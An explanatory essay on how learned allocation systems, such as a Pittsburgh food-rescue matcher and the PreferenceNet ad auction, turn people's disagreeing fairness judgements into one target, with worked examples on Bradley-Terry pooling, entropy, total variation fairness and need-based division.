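# Whose preferences should a learned allocation system serve when people disagree about what is fair?

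## What does a learned allocation system learn from people?

A learned allocation system is software that distributes something scarce and learns from people's judgements what counts as a good division. Older systems use a formula that their designers wrote. Researchers have built or tested learned systems for allocating advertising slots, donated food and kidneys for transplant. The people who supply the judgements often disagree, and since a kidney can go to only one patient, the system needs a way to resolve their disagreement. Social choice theory studies this problem of how a group can turn many views into one decision. In a Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) described the field's central question as how to "arrive at cogent aggregative judgments about the society" when its members differ in their preferences, concerns and predicaments.

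412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, faces a small version of the problem every day. A shop or school kitchen calls with surplus food, a dispatcher picks a charity, and a volunteer delivers the food. On a busy day each dispatcher places more than a hundred donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues found in *WeBuildAI* (2019) that one fifth of the charities were getting 70 per cent of the food, largely because dispatchers chose what was convenient. They set out to build a matching algorithm from the judgements of the service's stakeholders, meaning anyone who donates to it, runs it, works for it or is affected by it.

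Suppose a grocer offers a carload of bread. One pantry is 12 minutes away, in a neighbourhood where 18 per cent of people live in poverty. Another is 42 minutes away, in a neighbourhood where 54 per cent do. Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so a dispatcher who always picks the nearest pantry will favour those areas. One who always picks the neediest will send volunteers on long drives and may run short of them.

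An *allocation rule* is a function that takes the facts of a case and returns who gets what. For a food donation, the facts are the donation and the list of charities. In the advertising auction built in *PreferenceNet* (Peri, Curry and colleagues, 2021), they are the advertisers' bids. The *target* is the single score that training pushes the system to maximise, so it shapes the rule. A *fairness measure* is a formula that scores how fair an allocation is. A crude one is the share of food that goes to the best-served fifth of charities, which is 0.70 at 412 Food Rescue and would be 0.20 if the food were spread evenly. A developer who puts a fairness measure straight into the target decides alone what fairness is. Peri and colleagues call the measures in earlier auction research "defensible but somewhat arbitrary", so they asked people instead.

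### What people report

A pantry manager who wants the bread for her own clients is expressing a wish for her own share. If she thinks no charity should go two months without a delivery, she is making a fairness judgement, which is a view about what division is fair for everyone. If she thinks the poorest neighbourhoods should come first, she is making a moral judgement about who deserves priority.

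The economist John Harsanyi sharply distinguished people's personal preferences from their moral preferences, which are those they would have as impartial observers who did not know which place in society would be their own. As Heath (1988) summarises his position, judgements about social welfare must rest on moral preferences, not personal ones. Mongin (2001) places the idea in a long philosophical tradition that treats impartiality as the mark of moral judgement, especially when people divide goods.

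Fairness judgements and priority judgements can both be impartial, but a designer has reason to distinguish them. A fairness judgement is about a whole division, whereas a priority judgement compares claimants. If every donation goes to the charity with the strongest claim, the same pantry may get the food week after week, and a person who agreed with each decision may still find the overall division unfair. Adding up priority judgements therefore does not yield a fairness judgement, unless the claims change as the food is given out.

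The kind of report a system receives depends heavily on the question people are asked. A bid in an auction expresses what the bidder wants for themselves. Peri and colleagues showed people two ways of dividing advertisements and asked which was more fair. Lee and colleagues showed people two charities and asked which should receive the donation. That is a question about priority, although listing how long ago each charity had last received food brought it closer to a question about fairness. No wording guarantees the intended kind of answer. A manager might consistently favour small pantries on principle or because they run one, and the recorded choices would look the same.

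### From a question to a delivery

*Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, divides the work into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision, and argues that every technical choice is also a choice about whose preferences matter. The food case can be divided more finely into six steps, and a person's view can be lost at each of them.

Somebody first has to choose whom to ask. The food service emailed its contact list, and 23 people took part. None were clients who eat the food, because the service had no contact details for them and the researchers judged that clients knew too little about the operation. Charity staff spoke on their behalf. People who speak for others can misjudge them. The service's own staff, for example, had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers gave the charities' needs equal weight. Eight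 of the 23 participants dropped out before the end because their schedules or jobs changed, and their views were kept only because the researchers had saved the models from their first session. *Whose?* describes a less visible loss, in which a developer who gathers more data from the people who produce the most of it learns little about those with less time, and so serves them worse.

The next step is to choose the options and their features, meaning the facts about each option that respondents see. Lee and colleagues collected candidate features from earlier interviews and kept the eight that came up most often and had reliable data, including travel time, poverty rate, the number of clients and the weeks since the last donation. How fast a charity can hand out food also came up but is not among the eight. The researchers withheld addresses and the type of organisation because these could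 hint at the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers. That is a good reason, but leaving out the type of organisation also meant that someone who would put shelters ahead of after-school programmes could not express that preference.

Allocation systems usually learn from pairwise comparisons, questions that ask a person which of two options is better. In one study, each participant compared randomly generated pairs of charities, answering 40 to 50 questions in an hour. Participants could also write an explicit scoring rule, which did not always match their pairwise answers. One employee's pairwise answers emphasised travel time, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, while the rule she wrote gave more weight to poverty and income. She had to pick one to represent her and chose the pairwise version, so the system did not use her more egalitarian rule.

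Lee and colleagues fitted a model to each person's answers to get a separate *preference vector*, a list of weights for how much that person cares about each feature. Suppose travel time and poverty are each scaled from 0 to 1, and the near pantry has values of 0.2 and 0.3 and the far one 0.7 and 0.9. A volunteer with weights of −1 on travel and 0.5 on poverty gives the near pantry a score of −0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05 and the far one −0.7 + 0.45 = −0.25, and so prefers the near one. A charity employee with weights of −0.5 and 1 gives them 0.2 and 0.55, and prefers the far one. Both want short drives and want to help poor neighbourhoods, and they differ only in how much extra travel they would accept to serve a poorer one.

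Some models that estimate each respondent's reliability along with the scores can do worse than ignore a dissenter. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes one such model, Crowd-BT, as a mixture of two models, one with the common scores and one with those scores reversed. The reversed model is meant to catch careless or malicious workers. But a sincere person who disagrees with the others on nearly every pair gives the same pattern of answers, so the fitting procedure counts their answers as evidence for the opposite view.

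Combining people's views into a target requires an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many views into one decision or ranking. The food service had the individual models vote on each donation. Peri and colleagues labelled each auction allocation by what most respondents preferred, so a narrow majority and a unanimous group can produce the same label. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many prominent developers of language models also reduce split votes to the majority's answer and discard the split as noise.

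The last step is optimisation, in which the system looks for the allocations with the highest target score. That score may include goals other than fairness. The auction's training objective rewards both the learned fairness score and the seller's revenue, and it penalises any gain that bidders could make by misstating what an item is worth to them. Optimisation also turns small differences in score into large differences in allocation. If one pantry scores 0.51 and another 0.50 whenever bread arrives, a system that always picks the highest score sends every loaf to the first, however many people preferred the second.

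### One score for many people

The usual tool for turning pairwise comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Each option i has a positive score p_i, and the chance that a respondent prefers option i to option j is

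P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

With a score of 3 for the near pantry and 1 for the far one, the chance that a respondent picks the near pantry is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Developers mostly run the calculation backwards. If 75 of 100 answers favour the near pantry, the best-fitting scores stand in the ratio 3 to 1. Scores of 6 and 2 would do equally well, since only the ratio has a meaning. (Lee and colleagues used a close relative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes a different shape of random error. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar results.)

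Different groups could have produced those 75 answers. All 100 people might share one view and, being a little unsure, each pick the near pantry three times out of four, or 75 people might pick it every time and 25 never. Developers fit a pooled model to the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives as the plain average of the respondents' individual probabilities. That average is 0.75 for both groups, so the scores are the same. More answers of the same kind may not help distinguish the groups. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise answers alone cannot reveal which types of respondent a pool contains, and identifying them would require people to rank three or more options.

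A developer who fits one score per option to everyone's answers treats the respondents as noisy observers of one shared truth. Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots on people's choices between answers, states this assumption most clearly. The method presumes a true reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise", as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues put it in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Halpern and colleagues observe that this view makes respondents interchangeable. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that pooling everyone's answers remains the standard approach and can give minority groups less weight. They examine alternatives on data about food donations, kidneys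 and other subjects.

It is often reasonable to assume that disagreement is error. If a hundred people estimate which of two pantries is closer, pooling their answers cancels much of the error. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. It looks less promising for fairness, because Peri and colleagues concluded from their survey that group preferences "rarely converge to a unifying model".

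The problem is easier to see with three options. Suppose twelve people each have a fixed ranking of a pantry, a shelter and a youth club. Five rank them pantry, shelter, club; four rank them club, pantry, shelter; and three rank them shelter, club, pantry. Each person compares all three pairs, and a developer fits the Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers. The best-fitting scores are 1.4 for the pantry and 1 each for the shelter and the club.

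| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pantry or shelter | 9 of 12 (75%) | 58% |
| Shelter or club | 8 of 12 (67%) | 50% |
| Pantry or club | 5 of 12 (42%) | 58% |

The model's predictions are wrong on every line, and on the last it predicts the wrong winner. The arithmetic is correct, but given which pairs people compared, the fit depends only on how many times each option won in total, a property that Hamilton and colleagues trace to a 1963 result. It doesn't matter who cast the votes or which rival the option beat. The pantry won 14 comparisons, and the shelter and the club won 11 each.

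The learned scores resemble an election result more than a measurement. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited answers and no limits on the scores it can assign, the model ranks options in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks another option below it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that this order need not match the average benefit to the people involved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens the fitted model to a "hidden social welfare function", a formula for weighing people against one another that nobody announced or chose.

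None of the twelve people gave the fitted model's ranking, which puts the pantry first and the shelter and the club tied for second. If a true order of merit underlies their answers, this isn't a problem, since the best estimate of a quantity often matches no single observation. If there is no such order, it is unclear what the model represents and why its ranking is a reason to give the pantry the bread.

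## Do entropy and total variation fairness match what people call fair?

Peri and colleagues trained some versions of their PreferenceNet auction on standard fairness measures and one on survey answers from 345 people. The version trained on people's answers divided ads much as the versions trained on total variation fairness and entropy did. But both measures favor an even spread, and the survey covered little else, so the similarity is weak evidence that either measure captures what people call fair.

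In an online advertising auction, advertisers bid for the chance to show an ad to a particular user. Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *ProportionNet*, stress that fairness here means fairness to the users, who do not bid. They describe research from 2015 in which men and women made the same Google searches and the men tended to see ads for better-paid jobs. Such a result can arise without anyone intending it. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, consider two equally qualified software engineers, one of whom is a parent. Sellers of children's products may outbid employers for the parent's attention, so the parent sees fewer job ads even if every employer bids the same amount for both engineers.

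### How RegretNet learns an auction

PreferenceNet extends RegretNet, a neural network that Dütting, Feng and colleagues designed to maximise a seller's revenue (*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, 2017). An auction is *strategyproof* if no bidder can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the most profitable strategyproof auction for a single item. Decades of further research only partly solved the problem for several items, so Dütting and colleagues trained RegretNet to approximate a solution.

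The network takes every advertiser's bid for every user and returns the probability z_ij that advertiser i shows an ad to user j, along with the amount each advertiser pays. That payment is a fraction, between 0 and 1, of what the advertiser bid for the items it expects to win, so an honest bidder never expects to lose money.

A network trained only to raise payments might end up rewarding dishonest bids. Training therefore includes a penalty for *regret*, the most a bidder could gain by lying while the other bids stay the same:

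regret_i = (i's highest possible profit from any bid) − (i's profit from an honest bid)

Suppose an ad slot is worth $1.00 to an advertiser, who bids that amount, wins and pays $0.80, for a profit of $0.20. If a bid of $0.90 would also have won, at a price of $0.70, the advertiser would have made $0.30 by lying. The $0.10 difference is the regret. During training, the program searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, then adjusts the network to make that lie less profitable. The auction would be strategyproof if regret were exactly zero, but training usually leaves a small amount, so the auction is nearly strategyproof.

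Measured regret depends on how thoroughly the program searches for profitable lies. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several learned auctions and found that the usual searches miss some of these lies. For one descendant of RegretNet, measured regret rose from 0.005 to 0.144 under another model's search settings. RegretNet's own settings were more reliable. The study did not test PreferenceNet, but PreferenceNet relies on the same kind of search, so its reported regret is best read as a minimum. Lying matters for fairness too, because Peri and colleagues measured fairness on honest bids, and bidders who profit from lying would change who sees what.

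The experiments use additive and unit-demand bidders. An additive bidder values a set of items at the sum of their values and can win all of them. A unit-demand bidder values a set at the value of its best item, and the auction gives each such bidder at most one item on average.

### Three formulas for an even spread

Total variation fairness (TVF) comes from Chawla and colleagues. They started from individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, and noticed a loophole in applying it one ad at a time. Suppose ten high-paying job ads each have a 6 per cent chance of reaching Bob and a 4 per cent chance of reaching Alice, who is equally qualified. No single gap is larger than 2 percentage points, yet Bob has a 60 per cent chance of seeing a high-paying ad and Alice has 40. An advertiser could even create the gap on purpose by posing as ten advertisers.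 TVF closes the loophole by adding up the gaps. For every pair of users j and k,

Σ_i |z_ij − z_ik| ≤ d(j, k)

where d(j, k) is a number from 0 to 1 for how different the two users are for the purpose of these ads. Two equally qualified engineers would have a distance near 0 for engineering jobs, so they would have to see nearly the same mix. An engineer and a nurse could have a larger distance. Most of the moral content of the rule sits in d, because whoever sets the distances decides which differences between people justify different treatment.

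The same idea extends to pages with several ad slots. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) gives the example of voter registration, where the total number of registration ads a user sees matters more than the number from any one source. However, *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) reports that TVF appears hard to satisfy while keeping the total value of the matches within a fixed fraction of the best achievable, and offers a weaker guarantee that covers only some sets of advertisers.

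Kuo and colleagues brought TVF into RegretNet as a penalty on any gap larger than d. Peri and colleagues kept the formula but set d = 0 for every pair of users, so each advertiser must reach every user with the same probability. Chawla and colleagues had warned against this kind of equality. In their example, Bob and Alice are equally qualified for a credit card, but only Bob is looking for daycare. Equal numbers of ads in each category would mean fewer daycare ads for Bob or fewer credit offers for Alice, which neither wants. Chawla and colleagues therefore applied TVF only within a category, and let users name the categories they cared about.

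The entropy measure looks at how each advertiser's ads are spread over users. Let s_ij be the share of advertiser i's total allocation that goes to user j. Then

entropy = −Σ_i Σ_j s_ij ln s_ij

which is highest when every advertiser's ads are spread evenly.

The third measure, a quota, sets a floor. It requires every advertiser's share of each user's ads to exceed a threshold t:

z_ij / (total allocation of user j) > t, for every i and j

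In their surveys, Peri and colleagues described allocations by how an ad was split between two demographic groups. For a single ad, the first two measures give these values:

| Split between group 1 and group 2 | Gap (TVF with d = 0) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.693 (the maximum) |
| 45/55 | 0.10 | 0.688 |
| 25/75 | 0.50 | 0.562 |
| 75/25 | 0.50 | 0.562 |

Swapping the two groups' shares changes neither entropy nor total variation. A job ad split 75/25 between group 1 and group 2 would therefore count as just as fair as one split 25/75, even if group 1 were mostly unemployed and group 2 mostly employed.

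The two measures also rank every split of a single ad in the same order, since both depend only on how far the split is from 50/50. They can disagree once there are two ads. Suppose one pair of ads has splits of 50/50 and 30/70, and another pair has 40/60 twice. The gaps add up to 0.40 in both cases, but the total entropy is 1.304 for the first pair and 1.346 for the second, so the pair with two mild imbalances ranks higher on entropy. The measures agree again on the fairest allocation, since TVF with d = 0 requires every advertiser's ads to be spread evenly, and entropy is also highest when they are.

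Neither measure depends on whether the imbalances in different ads favor the same group. If two job ads are both split 30/70, group 2 sees more of both, whereas if one is split 30/70 and the other 70/30, each group sees more of one. Many people would presumably find the second case fairer, but the gaps add up to 0.80 in both cases, and the entropies are also equal.

An allocation can score perfectly on TVF and entropy and still fail a quota. Suppose one advertiser has 90 per cent of every user's ads and another has 10 per cent. Both scores are perfect because each advertiser's ads are spread evenly over users, but the second advertiser falls short of any quota above 10 per cent.

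### How PreferenceNet learns from examples

PreferenceNet keeps RegretNet and adds a small second network, which takes an allocation and returns a score between 0 and 1. Peri and colleagues first train this scoring network on allocations labelled good or bad. To produce a label, they compare an allocation with a number of others and mark it good if it comes out ahead often enough. In the synthetic experiments a formula makes the comparisons, and in the human one the survey respondents do. Then they train the auction to minimise a combined loss:

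loss = −revenue + regret penalty − fairness score

The auction's allocations change during training and may end up unlike any of the original examples. So every five passes through the training data, the researchers add 5,000 of the auction's current allocations to the scoring network's examples. The scoring network labels these itself, because new human labels are expensive. If its labels don't match what people think of such allocations, the extra training reinforces the error.

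The respondents also had no say in how much fairness should count against revenue. Training produces many candidate versions of the auction, and Peri and colleagues chose among them using a score that weighted fairness at 45 per cent, low regret at 45 per cent and revenue at 10 per cent. Setting those weights is as much a value judgement as choosing the fairness measure.

To check the result, they introduced preference classification accuracy, the percentage of the auction's allocations that count as good. When the fairness measure has a known formula, they compute it for each allocation and apply a threshold. Human answers have no such formula, so they give each new allocation the label of the most similar one in the labelled set.

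When fairness was defined by a formula, learning from examples often did about as well as training on the formula directly. With two advertisers and two users, both methods satisfied TVF every time. PreferenceNet, which learns from examples, was less reliable in larger auctions. With four unit-demand advertisers and four users, it met the entropy standard in 67.4 per cent of cases, against 100 per cent for direct training. With ten advertisers and five users, it never met the standard, while direct training always did. Both methods almost never met the quota in the larger additive auctions. The results for human answers come only from auctions with two advertisers and two users, so they do not show whether the system could meet a target learned from people in an auction of realistic size.

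In those two-by-two auctions PreferenceNet scored 100 per cent on the human data, and Peri and colleagues conclude that it perfectly captured human preferences. The score means that every allocation tested was most similar to one with a good label. The group's answers had already been merged into those labels, so the score measures agreement with the group's verdict, not with each respondent, and someone who disagreed with every label would not have lowered it.

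### What the respondents saw

Peri and colleagues ran both surveys on Cint, a platform that pays people to answer questionnaires, with English speakers in the United States.

In the first survey, 140 people read a definition that called an allocation fair if two similar demographic groups see ads at similar rates. Examples showed a 45/55 split as fair and a 25/75 split as unfair. Respondents then judged eight single ads and 30 pairs of ads. The survey was meant to measure how consistently people apply a rule they have just read.

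Respondents tended to switch from "fair" to "not fair" at a TVF score of about 0.7, and disagreement was greatest near that point. This threshold is surprisingly high, because every percentage in the questions lay between 30 and 70, which limits the sum of the gaps for two ads to 0.8. If the score is that sum, people accepted 33/67 splits for both ads as "similar rates", even though one group would get about twice as much of each ad as the other. The version of TVF in PreferenceNet allows no gap.

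Some disagreement remained even in the clear cases. The researchers' noise model has a floor of 15 per cent, meaning that about one answer in seven goes the wrong way however far the case is from the boundary. They take this as a sign that human understanding of fairness is inherently noisy, but some of the noise may have other causes. The definition leaves open how similar the rates must be, so one person may consistently draw the line at 0.6 and another at 0.8, and they will disagree about scores in between without either making a mistake. Two worked examples in the paper's supplement also have identical numbers, with both ads split 30/70, but one is labelled fair and the other unfair. This is probably a misprint, but it could account for some of the disagreement if respondents saw it.

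Peri and colleagues then tested whether such noise would harm training. They flipped more than a quarter of the labels in the synthetic experiments, mostly in borderline cases, and report that PreferenceNet still worked in most of the experiments. But in the additive two-by-two auction, the score for the quota fell from 100 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

The second survey supplied the human training data. Its 345 respondents received no definition of fairness. They chose the fairer of two cases, first in eight comparisons of single ads and then in 30 comparisons of pairs of ads. When asked afterwards how they had decided, some described a rule, and every rule the paper quotes measures distance from an even split. Others could not state a rule. One person wrote, "I went with what looked more even".

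These comments support evenness as a description of what people did, but the questions gave them little else to go on. Each case consisted of percentages for two unnamed groups. Respondents were not told what the ads were for, whether one group needed them more or whether anyone had earned better access, so need and desert could not affect their answers. The cases could also hardly reveal a preference for a quota. If two companies buy the same number of ads and every figure lies between 30 and 70, neither company's share of what a group sees can fall below 30 per cent, so respondents who cared about a lower minimum never saw a case that violated it.

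### Reading the distances

Peri and colleagues compared the trained auctions by drawing 20,000 random sets of bids and measuring the average distance between the allocations each pair of auctions produced.

| Auctions compared | Unit-demand | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers and TVF | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Human answers and entropy | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Human answers and quota | 0.009 | 0.032 |
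| TVF and entropy | 0.002 | 0.001 |

These distances are small. A two-by-two auction has four probabilities, one for each pair of advertiser and user. If the difference is spread equally across all four, a distance of 0.005 is a quarter of a percentage point on each. The table of distances has no margins of error, so it is unclear whether a distance of 0.004 is reliably smaller than one of 0.005.

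It also has no entry for an ordinary RegretNet auction trained without any fairness goal. All four auctions were trained to raise revenue and reduce regret, which would make their allocations more similar even if their fairness goals had little in common. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from the fairness goals.

Only the additive quota auction differs greatly from the human-trained auction. It is 16 times as far from it as the TVF and entropy auctions are, and it earned less, 0.60 on average against 0.87 for both the human-trained and TVF auctions. This is decent evidence that the survey answers did not lead to a quota, but given the limits of what the questions could reveal, it does not show that people reject quotas.

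Peri and colleagues give two reasons why the standard measures do not match the human data perfectly: group preferences rarely converge on one model, and eliciting preferences is noisy. Both are plausible, but we cannot separate them using this experiment, because the researchers merged the answers into a single set of labels before training. Asking the same people the same questions twice would help to separate the two explanations. So would checking how well each measure predicts each person's own choices, which would also test the measures more directly than comparing auctions trained on them. The gaps are also small, so there may not be much to explain.

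In the paper's supplement, Peri and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the match. They observe that PreferenceNet tends to learn the simplest function that fits its examples, which may be why the human-trained auction resembles the TVF and entropy auctions. If so, the resemblance is partly due to the network and would have appeared even if people had answered somewhat differently.

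### What happened when the labels disagreed

Peri and colleagues support that suggestion with an experiment using mixed labels. They divided the training allocations into three sets and labelled one by TVF, one by entropy and one by the quota, as if three groups with different views of fairness had each judged some of the examples. They varied the size of the sets and measured how often the finished auction satisfied each view.

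With unit-demand bidders, the auctions satisfied all three views at least 93 per cent of the time, whatever the mixture. With additive bidders the results were erratic:

| Share of labels (TVF / entropy / quota) | TVF satisfied | Entropy satisfied | Quota satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 61.7% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 25% / 25% / 50% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
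| 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 59.4% | 75.7% | 57.5% |

Peri and colleagues report no clear correlation between the weight of a view in the training data and what the auction learned. The quota did best when it had a quarter of the labels and worst when it had half. TVF also did worse with half the labels than it did in the entropy-heavy mixture, where it had a quarter.

The second row shows that an additive auction can satisfy all three views almost all the time, so an unavoidable conflict between them cannot explain the failure in the third row. When half the labels came from the quota, training did not find such an auction, and the one it found served none of the three groups well. If the groups had been real, the largest would have had as much cause for complaint as the others, and no one could have told them which decision had gone against them.

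The table only partly supports Peri and colleagues' claim that almost all the models favoured TVF and entropy over the quota. In three of the four additive mixtures, the auction satisfied the quota more often than TVF. Entropy fits the claim better, since it had the highest score, or tied for it, in six of the eight mixtures. Each mixture has only one result, so some of the variation may be due to chance in training.

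The experiment was also an easier case than real disagreement. The three sets did not overlap, so no allocation had conflicting labels, whereas real respondents may judge the same allocation in opposite ways.

A related simulation used a single measure but spread the good examples over several separate ranges of it. PreferenceNet tended to satisfy only part of this pattern. Two groups with different ideals could produce such a pattern, with good labels clustered around each ideal and bad labels in between. The auction might then settle near one group's ideal only because it was easier to learn.

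### Learned auctions since PreferenceNet

Research on learned auctions has continued, but recent designs still tend to take their idea of fairness from a formula. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, built one for airport landing and take-off slots. They measure fairness with the Jain index, which for n bidders with gains u_1 to u_n is

J = (Σ_i u_i)² / (n Σ_i u_i²)

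Jain's index equals 1 when all gains are equal. For two airlines with gains of 1 and 3, it is 16 / (2 × 10) = 0.8. The index measures equality between bidders, whereas total variation fairness concerns the users who see the ads. Pham and colleagues map the trade-offs between revenue, total value and fairness. A regulator can use this map to choose a trade-off, but not to choose between definitions of fairness.

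The word entropy can mislead, because it does not always refer to a measure of fairness. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of an auction's allocations to describe how uncertain it is which bidder will win each item. Their main concern is that learned auctions remain too opaque to audit. They look for features inside a trained network that track outcomes such as revenue, then strengthen or weaken each feature to see whether the outcome changes. A method like this might eventually show what a scoring network has learned from people's answers, though Kong and colleagues tested it on an auction with no learned fairness score.

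In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review learned auctions, tax policies and redistribution schemes, and judge the research to be largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They ask, "When stakeholders disagree, how do we choose which policy to adopt?" and treat the question as open.

Outside auctions, some researchers have used people's judgements in other ways. *Learning Fair and Preferable Allocations through Neural Network* (2024) describes a network that learns unwritten allocation rules from past examples. Since people's decisions can be biased, the network learns only the order in which participants take turns picking items. Any order satisfies a standard fairness property, so the examples cannot lead to a division that violates it. In *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026), the system proposes a division and participants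 report a fairness violation if they find one. Research groups sharing a laboratory, for instance, might object at the end of a week that one group got most of the good time slots. This takes much less effort than making dozens of comparisons, but the designer still chooses the fairness property, and complaints are likely to come from people who want a larger share for themselves.

The work closest to filling the gap in PreferenceNet concerns the distance d, which Peri and colleagues set to zero. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn it from people. They ask experts whether person i is more similar to person j or to person k, a question that is often easier to answer than how similar two people are. The answers follow a version of the Bradley-Terry model:

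P(i is closer to k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / (exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k)))

If the squared distance from i to j is 2 and from i to k is 1, an expert picks k as more similar to i about 73 per cent of the time. The algorithm uses many such answers to work out how much each feature of a person should count towards the distance.

With a learned d in place of zero, TVF could allow a qualified engineer and an unqualified one to see different job ads while still protecting two equally qualified engineers. It would then measure something closer to "treat like cases alike" than to "treat everyone the same". But Olson and colleagues also assume a single true answer, so if two experts disagree about whether a career break makes two applicants less alike, the algorithm counts their disagreement as error.

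## What do people want from an allocation besides an even spread?

Sometimes people want only an even spread. Suppose 12 boxes of bread arrive for two pantries that serve the same number of equally poor clients. If each extra box helps a pantry slightly less than the one before, moving a box from a pantry with seven to one with five raises the total benefit and helps the worse-served pantry. At six each, neither pantry has reason to envy the other. Entropy is also highest at six each, so it is a reasonable summary of these concerns when claimants are identical and the good divides easily.

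With two claimants and a fixed total, entropy also ranks uneven splits in the same order as a concern for the worse-served claimant would, because whatever one side loses the other gains. In the survey by Peri and colleagues, the two groups' percentages for each ad added up to 100, so a respondent who cared only about the worse-served group would have judged single ads exactly as one who cared about evenness did. With three claimants, the two rankings can differ. Shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent have a higher entropy than shares of 25, 25 and 50 per cent (1.055 against 1.040), but they leave the worst-served claimant with less.

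Outside such simple cases, claimants differ, and some goods spoil or cannot be split. Many people might then reject an even division.

### Need, desert and responsibility

*Judgments of Distributive Justice* describes a survey in which people had to divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith "in as just a manner as possible". The two men differed in at most one respect, such as how much grapefruit they needed, how nutritious they believed it to be or how much they liked it. The survey tested an old rule that people's shares should be proportional to their claims. If Smith needs twice as much as Jones, the rule gives him eight grapefruit and Jones four. Giving them six each has a higher entropy (0.693 against 0.637), so anyone who thinks need justifies a larger share will reject the division that scores highest on entropy.

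In the food case, if one pantry has 300 clients and the other 100, a developer can easily fix the problem by measuring how evenly the food is spread over clients instead of pantries. The best split of 12 boxes is then nine and three. Tastes and beliefs are harder to handle. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, studied how far each of these differences could account for an unequal division. A person may think that a medical need for grapefruit justifies a larger share but that liking it does not. A formula that records only how much each recipient gains would treat the two alike.

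People also care about how an inequality arose. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Two workers had done a job, and one stood to get six dollars and the other nothing. A spectator with no stake in the result decided whether to redistribute the money. According to the slides for *Fairness across the world* (2020), the inequality came from luck for some spectators and from merit for others, while a third group could redistribute only at a cost.

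A split of six dollars and nothing has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, whatever its cause. The spectators' decisions depended heavily on what caused the split and much less on the cost of redistribution. In a related experiment in the United States and Norway, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that replacing luck with merit as the source of inequality caused a "huge increase" in how much inequality people accepted, while adding a cost to redistribution made almost no difference.

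What people deserve depends on what they are responsible for. Someone may have worked less because the work paid less or because earlier discrimination gave them little reason to try. Andre found that judgements of merit can be "shallow" in such cases, because people judge someone by their choices even when racism or poverty shaped those choices. A system trained on these judgements would learn to reward effort and make little allowance for circumstances.

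### Total benefit and the worst-off

Entropy depends only on shares, so it stays the same if half of everyone's food is thrown away. It can even rise when something is wasted. In *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children*, Choshen-Hillel and Nahari imagine a father with five lollipops and two daughters. He can give one girl three and the other two, or give each girl two and throw the last one away. The wasteful division has the higher entropy, 0.693 against 0.673.

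Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, tested how people make such trade-offs. Each participant played a hotel manager who had to serve one drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and the participant chose one, then repeated the task with new numbers until they had made 20 choices. In one of the tables, the numbers were as follows (the entropies are added here):

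| Drink | Enjoyment of the two guests | Total | Worse-off guest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 0.683 |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 0.666 |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 0.580 |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 0.410 |

The guests' enjoyment is most even with the first drink, but both would enjoy the second more. The third gives the most enjoyment in total, and the fourth makes one guest as happy as possible.

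Gates and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices to find which of these four goals described them best. In the main version, which had 36 participants, helping the worse-off guest best described 83 per cent of participants, and evenness best described 6 per cent. They scored evenness by multiplying the two guests' shares of the enjoyment, which ranks the drinks exactly as entropy does when there are two guests. Weights learned from half the participants on half the tables correctly predicted 73 per cent of the other participants' choices on the remaining tables, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

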